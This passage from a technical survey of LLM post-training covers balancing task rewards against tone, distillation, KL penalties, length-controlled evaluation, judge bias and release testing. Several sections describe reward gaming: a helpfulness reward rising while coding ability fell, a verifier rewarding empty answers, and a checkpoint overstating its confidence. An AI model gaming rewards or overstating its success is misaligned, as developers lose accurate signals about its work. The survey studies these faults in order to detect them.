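| R1: second SFT, reasoning and general data | 55.8 → 62.1 | AIME 2024: 74.0 → 78.1 |
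| R1: final RL, mixed rewards | 62.1 → 87.6 | AIME 2024: 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B: preference tuning | 30.4 → 49.8 | MATH: 63.4 → 59.9 |
| Tülu 3 405B: RLVR | 49.8 → 51.4 | MATH: 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Tülu 3: preference tuning and RLVR | 7.9 → 39.9 | GSM8K: 78.8 → 88.4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT: VerIF alone | 7.9 → 22.0 | GSM8K: 78.8 → 83.4 |

R1's chat score rose by 25 points in the final stage without any loss in maths, and its ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Part of this gain may have come from the training reward's similarity to the tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers created preference pairs for the helpfulness reward model by asking DeepSeek-V3 to compare replies in ArenaHard's format. They kept pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing replies, which should have limited padding.

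DeepSeek-AI kept preference rewards brief because of reward hacking, which showed up in coding. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This suggests that developers can test reasoning at regular intervals while a preference reward is active, and stop using that reward when the reasoning score starts to fall as the reward rises.

Tülu 3 puts preference tuning before RLVR. Its maths score fell during preference tuning and more than recovered during RLVR. R1 introduced preferences at the end, and its maths score did not fall. Either order can therefore work, but the two recipes also differ in size, data and algorithm, so these results do not show which order is better. Peng and colleagues' comparison of VerIF with the finished Tülu 3 is more informative about leaving preferences out. VerIF scored higher on IFEval (84.5 against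 79.7) but 18 points lower on chat.

Adding general training late can weaken a model's reasoning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two final stages, one that combines thinking and non-thinking modes in a single model and one of general reinforcement learning. The last stage improved instruction-following and agent performance, and the model followed requests to switch modes almost perfectly. But over the two stages, its thinking mode got worse at AIME 2024 and at LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The Qwen team suspects that the broader training weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss in return for versatility. R1's final stage, which still included reasoning prompts, shows that such a loss isn't inevitable.

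Some 2026 recipes narrow the final training stage. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a last round of reinforcement learning that uses only instruction-following data, after SFT has taught the model to answer with or without reasoning. Rufus-Air was instead trained on a mix of checkable prompts and longer conversations, and it improved on both kinds of instruction test.

### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

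Developers can also avoid conflict between rewards by training a separate model for each. A maths specialist can learn from a verifier and a chat specialist from a reward model, both starting from the same checkpoint. The developer then has to combine the two models.

Merging averages the models' weights, which takes little compute and no further training. It works only when the models share an architecture, and works best when their weights haven't moved far from a common starting point. A merged model can also respond in the style of one original model when the other's is wanted. A.X K1 merged a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model and warned that the result might write long chains of thought even in non-thinking mode. To prevent this, it trained the merged model on the same prompts answered both with reasoning and directly.

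Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the specialists. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own reply, and the specialist for that kind of prompt computes the probability it would have given each token. Suppose the student starts its pancake reply with "750". The student gives that opening a probability of 0.6, but the chat specialist gives it only 0.1. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.6 / 0.1), or about 1.8, so training makes that opening less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a verifier gives one score for the whole reply.

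The choice of specialist can therefore determine the student's tone. If the developer sends the pancake question to the maths specialist, the student learns to answer it as that specialist would, perhaps curtly. Developers should choose the specialist deliberately for prompts in which a worried user needs a calculation.

Two technical reports from 2026 describe distilling several specialists into one model at full scale. *Motif 3* (2026) distils seven specialists into a general SFT model, with no verifier reward and no KL penalty towards a reference policy at that stage. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve specialists. It chooses on-policy distillation over SFT on the specialists' replies because SFT never shows the student how to continue after its own mistakes. Its distillation objective also concentrates the student on replies to which the specialist assigns high probability.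 This helps transfer skills but could make conversation more uniform.

Training a model to specialise in one domain usually makes it worse in others. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), five specialist models for text and images each led in their own domain and trailed in the others. The developers merged them to give the student a good starting point, then distilled from the originals. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that a student trained this way from six specialists recovered 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. If a specialist had raised a score from 50 to 70, a 97% recovery would mean a score of 69.4. These results concern multimodal skills, and a model could recover nearly all of them while losing its warmth, so a developer who uses a chat specialist has to measure how much of its tone the student keeps.

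### What the KL penalty and replayed chat data protect

The KL penalty preserves the balance between equally rewarded replies, but small differences in reward can outweigh it. In the first section's example, 20% of the reference policy's replies were considerate and correct, and 40% were curt and correct. Removing only the wrong answers gives a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.6), or 0.51. Removing the considerate replies too raises it to ln(1 / 0.4), or 0.92. With β at 0.05, removing the considerate replies increases the penalty by 0.05 × 0.41, or about 0.02.

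Considerate replies make up a third of the correct ones, so a reward advantage of 0.06 for curt replies is enough to offset the KL penalty for dropping the considerate ones. The length penalty of 0.0025 per token from the first section gave curt replies an advantage of 0.1. With β at 0.001, the value DeepSeek-AI used, an advantage of about 0.001 would be enough, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

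DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. This lets the policy keep learning, but the penalty then keeps it close to its most recent style instead of the one it learned in SFT. If training reached the optimum in each period, a reward that multiplied the odds of a curt reply by 7.4 in the first period would do so again in the second, multiplying them by about 55 in total.

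A stronger penalty protects style but hinders the model from learning what the reward is meant to teach, because it discourages every change in the model's replies. In the CALIF experiments, a penalty strong enough to preserve the quality of replies almost stopped a small model from learning to follow instructions. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a frozen copy of the student as an additional teacher, which similarly limits how far the model moves from its starting point during distillation.

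Replaying chat data is more selective, because the developer chooses which behaviour to rehearse. For R1's second SFT stage, DeepSeek-AI combined about 600,000 reasoning examples with 200,000 others, including writing, factual questions and translation, and reused part of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. The IFEval score rose from 72.0 to 78.1 in this stage, and the chat and maths scores in the table above also rose. DeepSeek-AI credits the general data for the better chat score, but it didn't publish a run without it.

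Replay can take little compute. The general examples in R1's mixture averaged 1,420 tokens, compared with 5,355 for the whole dataset, so they made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. However, replay preserves only the behaviour that the examples contain. Most of R1's examples had a single turn, and DeepSeek-AI warns that this may have limited the model's ability to hold longer conversations. A developer who wants an agent to keep explaining its work after many tool calls needs to replay long sessions in which the agent does so.

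### Methods and evidence

The evidence ratings below apply to combining task success with conversational style, so a method that works well for maths alone may have a low rating.

| Method | What it protects | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards, with a cap on tone | The ranking of right answers above wrong ones | Weak: the arithmetic is sound, but policies still pursued the easier reward first |
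| Gating tone on correctness | Task success | Moderate: it worked for length in maths, but tone is untested |
| Multiplying rewards | Task success and reply length | Moderate: it worked on small models in separate chat and maths runs |
| Confining tone to bands | Correctness first, then quality among similar answers | Weak: the gains were in maths, with a maths reward model |
| Normalising rewards separately | Rewards that vary little | Moderate: it helped with tools, maths and translation, but hardly changed chat scores and failed in one small project |
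| Brief preference training after reasoning RL | Chat quality and reasoning | Moderate: R1's scores improved on both, without a controlled comparison |
| Distilling specialists into one model | Each specialist's skills | Weak for tone: the measured recovery was in multimodal tasks |
| KL penalty | The balance between equally rewarded replies | Strong in theory, weak in practice when β is small or the reference policy changes |
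| Replayed chat data | The kinds of conversation in the examples | Moderate: chat and reasoning improved together in R1, but other changes may have contributed |

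## Testing a trained model's conversation before release

Many of the methods above change a reward to remove one fault, such as a preference for long replies. To check whether the change worked, developers often score the new reward model on a fixed test set of prompts and replies, like RewardBench 2, which Fein and colleagues used to test their length correction.

A reward model's good score on a test set of other models' replies is weak evidence about the finished model, because the policy is trained on rewards for its own replies. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

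### Four outcomes with the same test score

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can't use a fixed test set to tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in it. They construct four cases that have the same test set, reward model and correction, and differ only in the reference policy.

The abstract traits in the proof could be, for example, length, confidence and quality. Suppose only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three, each measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length from the sum. Because the traits are unrelated in the test set, the correction appears to affect nothing else.

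In the reference policy's own replies, however, the traits may be related. If its long replies tend to hedge, rewarding length also makes the policy hedge more, and removing that reward makes it more confident. For traits with a bell-shaped distribution, removing length changes the average of each other trait at the optimum by:

change in trait = −(correlation with length in the reference policy's replies) / β

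The table adapts the four cases, with β at 1.

| Long replies from the reference policy are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (−0.5) and equally confident (0) | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Worse (−0.5) and less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better (+0.25) and less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | −0.25 | Shifted bias |
| Better (+0.5) and equally confident (0) | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

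Every test that uses only the fixed set gives the same result in all four cases, because the set is identical in each. The third case is reward bias substitution, as in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all replies to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The comparison within a prompt matters more because algorithms such as GRPO compare replies to the same prompt.

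Tests based on rankings also don't measure the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to report the rewards' scale before and after a correction.

### Testing the policy's own replies

To test a corrected reward, a developer can optimise one policy with the old reward and another with the corrected one, then compare their replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the developer can distinguish the correction's four possible outcomes by measuring the change in true quality and in each unwanted trait that the correction didn't target.

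The developer can do this test without a full training run, either by letting each reward model pick the best of several sampled replies or by running reinforcement learning briefly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a reference policy from another model family.

The remedy needs a measure of true quality, which is easy to find for a sum but not for a wedding toast. It also covers only the traits being tracked, so measuring length, confidence and sycophancy wouldn't have caught OpenAI's goblins. Averages can also hide changes, for example if half the replies get longer and half get shorter.

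Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference training and found none with the published evidence needed to confirm that it worked. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, either in the published results or in a retest. Another 12 improved the policy's replies, but their papers didn't report side effects on a stated list of traits. The papers on the other 13 didn't measure whether the policy's replies improved. Some of these methods may work well, but the published evidence doesn't rule out that they shifted the bias to another trait.

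### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval does test a model's own replies, so the proof doesn't apply to it, although it doesn't report side effects on other traits. The model answers 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Because the judge favours longer answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit this formula to the judge's choices:

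P(model wins) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction)

The "model" term measures the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and the "instruction" term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Here d is the length difference, s its standard deviation, and φ the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts only slightly more than a large one. Setting d to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

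The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues also added instructions about length to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt and found that the correction made the score harder to raise by padding.

| Added instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible, but keep all necessary information | 22.9% | 41.9% |
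| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Padding barely changes the length-controlled win rate, but the rate can also fail to show when a model is too brief. Asking for concise answers lowered the raw win rate by 27 points and the controlled rate by only 8. The 27-point drop may partly reflect the judge's bias against short answers and partly reflect missing content. The formula can't separate these effects because both vary with length.

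Suppose a model would match the baseline at equal length, but its answers are one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's and φ is 1.5. Its raw win rate on an average instruction is 24%, and its length-controlled rate is 50%. If it lost because it left out the eggs, the length-controlled rate removes the penalty for omitting a sentence the answer needed.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control also requires some long and some short replies from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model is always curt, it has no long replies from which to estimate its performance at the baseline's length.

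Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and leaving only some of the best intact. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a term to limit how much of a poor result the fitting procedure could attribute to length. This reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Developers should therefore read both rates alongside the average reply length. If the raw rate is much lower than the controlled rate, the replies may be too short.

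### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to people's votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine two models, one that gives accurate but terse answers and another that is less accurate but writes long, flowery answers. To separate style from substance, they add four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: token count and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists.

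Style control divides each difference between two replies, such as length, by the total for both replies. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33. The curt and considerate pancake replies, with about 5 and 45 tokens, differ by 0.8. Length had a much larger effect on votes than formatting did. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

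In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the style features it measured. A language model labelled the tone of each reply from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies beat negative ones at the same rate. But length still accounted for most of the measured style effect, with a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one.

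Both analyses are observational. Longer or friendlier replies may also be better, in which case style control removes some real quality from the score. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, since people may vote against slow models.

Style control is useful for comparing models' knowledge and reasoning, but it removes the effects of style, which a team worried about curtness wants to measure. If two models give the same facts, one coldly and one warmly, a ranking that controls for tone should place them close together. The team should compare the rankings with and without style control and treat the difference as information about style.

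### Checking the judge

Language models used as judges have biases that vary between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most judges favoured longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but preferred complete replies to truncated ones. Changing the judge can therefore change which of two checkpoints appears better.

A reply's tone and authorship can also affect how a judge model scores it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and recommends using a judge from a different model family than the one being tested. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that recent judges of text and images still favour their own replies, and that the length of replies influences them more than the order does. Self-preference doesn't always decide the result, though. When Dubois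 and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the judge, it ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

A judge biased towards brevity and confidence could reward the same damage that a strong length penalty causes. A developer can check for this with two edited versions of the considerate pancake reply, one with added filler and one without the sentence about the eggs. The judge should choose the original over each edited version, regardless of which reply comes first. If it chooses the padded version, it favours length, and if it chooses the version without the egg sentence, it favours brevity over content.

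### Behaviour tests at Cursor

Coding benchmarks usually check whether the program works, not whether the agent was pleasant to work with. The Cursor Research Team runs five smaller tests of behaviour and quality alongside its main benchmark, CursorBench. The examples below are invented and use the date-export task from earlier.

| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | How the agent handles an ambiguous prompt | "The dates are wrong. Fix them." The agent asks which time zone to use or states its choice. |
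| Instruction-following | Whether it follows system prompts, user prompts, rules and skills | A project rule forbids new software libraries, so the agent doesn't add one. |
| Eager editing | Whether it answers a question without editing code | "Why does the export use UTC?" The agent explains and changes nothing. |
| Code quality | The quality of code and comments | The comments explain the fix but don't contain pages of reasoning. |
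| Interruption | How it responds when the user interrupts | "Leave last year's reports alone." The agent keeps its other work and spares those reports. |

Cursor builds each test by choosing a kind of behaviour, finding examples that bring it out and writing a rubric. Other developers can do the same with their own users' requests. Each test also needs cases where the opposite behaviour is right. An agent that never edited anything would pass every case that tests for eager editing, so that test should also include requests for changes, and the intent test should include some clear requests.

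During training, Cursor runs its evaluations on a fixed version of its production software, so the agent has the same tools and system prompt as in the product. This rules out some other possible causes of user complaints. The technical report's results section gives scores for CursorBench and two public benchmarks but not for the five smaller tests, so it doesn't show whether Cursor's behaviour rewards worked.

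### A minimum standard for RLVR

Tu and colleagues advise rewarding instruction-following or testing it separately, and their proposed minimum standard for claims about RLVR requires one or the other. A developer who rewards instruction-following should still test it separately, using kinds of conditions that the training data didn't include, and should also score response quality.

The standard also has requirements for measuring task success:

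- **Equal attempts.** The models before and after RLVR must get the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so comparing eight attempts with one would exaggerate the effect of training. Developers should plot accuracy against the number of attempts and use at least three random seeds.
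- **Unanswered questions and confidence.** Each accuracy score needs the number of questions the model didn't attempt, its accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and its calibration error. Otherwise a model can appear to improve just by guessing more often.
- **A judge stress test.** If a judge scores the replies, it must score the same replies under several versions of its prompt, and the developer must report how much the scores vary.
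- **A contamination check.** The developer must check whether the model saw the test during training, and include at least one test that it hasn't seen. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still gave the right answer to 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, but to none from AIME 2025.

These checks can change a result considerably. One small model had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7% but scored 30.9% when Tu and colleagues tested it under their standard conditions. The difference may come partly from how each test counted attempts, so Tu and colleagues ask developers to report their test settings.

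### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains two checkpoints of a coding assistant, A and B, from the same starting model with different sets of rewards. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer tests each checkpoint on 1,000 requests, of which half include one checkable condition and 200 are ambiguous. A simulated user answers any questions the model asks.

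| Measure | Before RL | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 58% | 65% | 68% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| Response quality (1–10), requests with a condition | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Response quality (1–10), other requests | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Tokens in the final message, requests with a condition | 125 | 122 | 38 |
| Tokens in the final message, other requests | 115 | 118 | 112 |
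| Asks a question when the request is ambiguous | 40% | 45% | 18% |
| Asks a question when the request is clear | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Stops before finishing, without a good reason | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Average stated confidence of success | 70% | 74% | 88% |

B leads on both headline measures, task success and constraint satisfaction, with a simple average of 77 to 69.5. But its 3-point lead in task success is within the margin of error of about 4 points for samples of this size. Its 12-point lead in constraint satisfaction is real, since the margin there is about 5 points.

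B's lead comes with worse answers. When a request includes a condition, B's final messages are less than a third of their original length and their quality is 2 points lower. On other requests, length and quality have hardly changed. A length penalty on the final message would probably have shortened answers to both kinds of request, so the likelier cause is a verifier reward that gives full credit to empty answers. A length-controlled win rate could understate this fault, because B's worst answers are also its shortest.

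B's replies to ambiguous requests also include a clarifying question less than half as often as the starting model's. Its stated confidence is 20 points above its success rate, compared with 12 points before training and 9 for A. This suggests that training rewarded B for finished work but not for asking questions or admitting doubt. The two checkpoints stop early about equally often, so there is no sign that either set of rewards taught the model to give up.

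On these results, the developer should release A and keep B for further work. Real teams also pass over checkpoints with the best headline score. Lambert reports that Olmo 3's developers chose a checkpoint with better maths, coding and reasoning scores over those that did best on judge-scored chat benchmarks.

Other faulty rewards would leave different patterns:

| Change from the starting model | Reward to suspect first |
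|---|---|
| More conditions met, but shorter and worse answers where there is a condition | A verifier reward that doesn't check whether the reply answers the request |
| Shorter final messages on all kinds of request, with lower quality or more confident mistakes | A length penalty that covers the final message |
| Fewer questions on ambiguous requests, and confidence rising faster than success | A correctness reward that gives nothing for asking or admitting doubt |
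| Longer replies and higher judged quality, but no more task success | A preference reward that favours length |
| More questions on clear requests | A behaviour reward for asking, whether or not the answer helps |
| More early stopping, with less work before each stop | A length penalty on the work itself |
| More early stopping, with polite admissions of failure | Too large a reward for admitting failure |

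The developer should decide before the test how large a change in each measure would matter. With ten independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change by luck. The developer should therefore retest any unexpected change on new prompts.

A pattern in the test results can point to a likely cause, and a new training run can confirm it. For B, the developer could train again from the same starting model, adding only a score for whether the reply answers the request. If quality on requests with a condition returns to about 7, the verifier reward caused the empty answers. If the model still asks clarifying questions on only 18% of ambiguous requests, that problem needs a separate fix.
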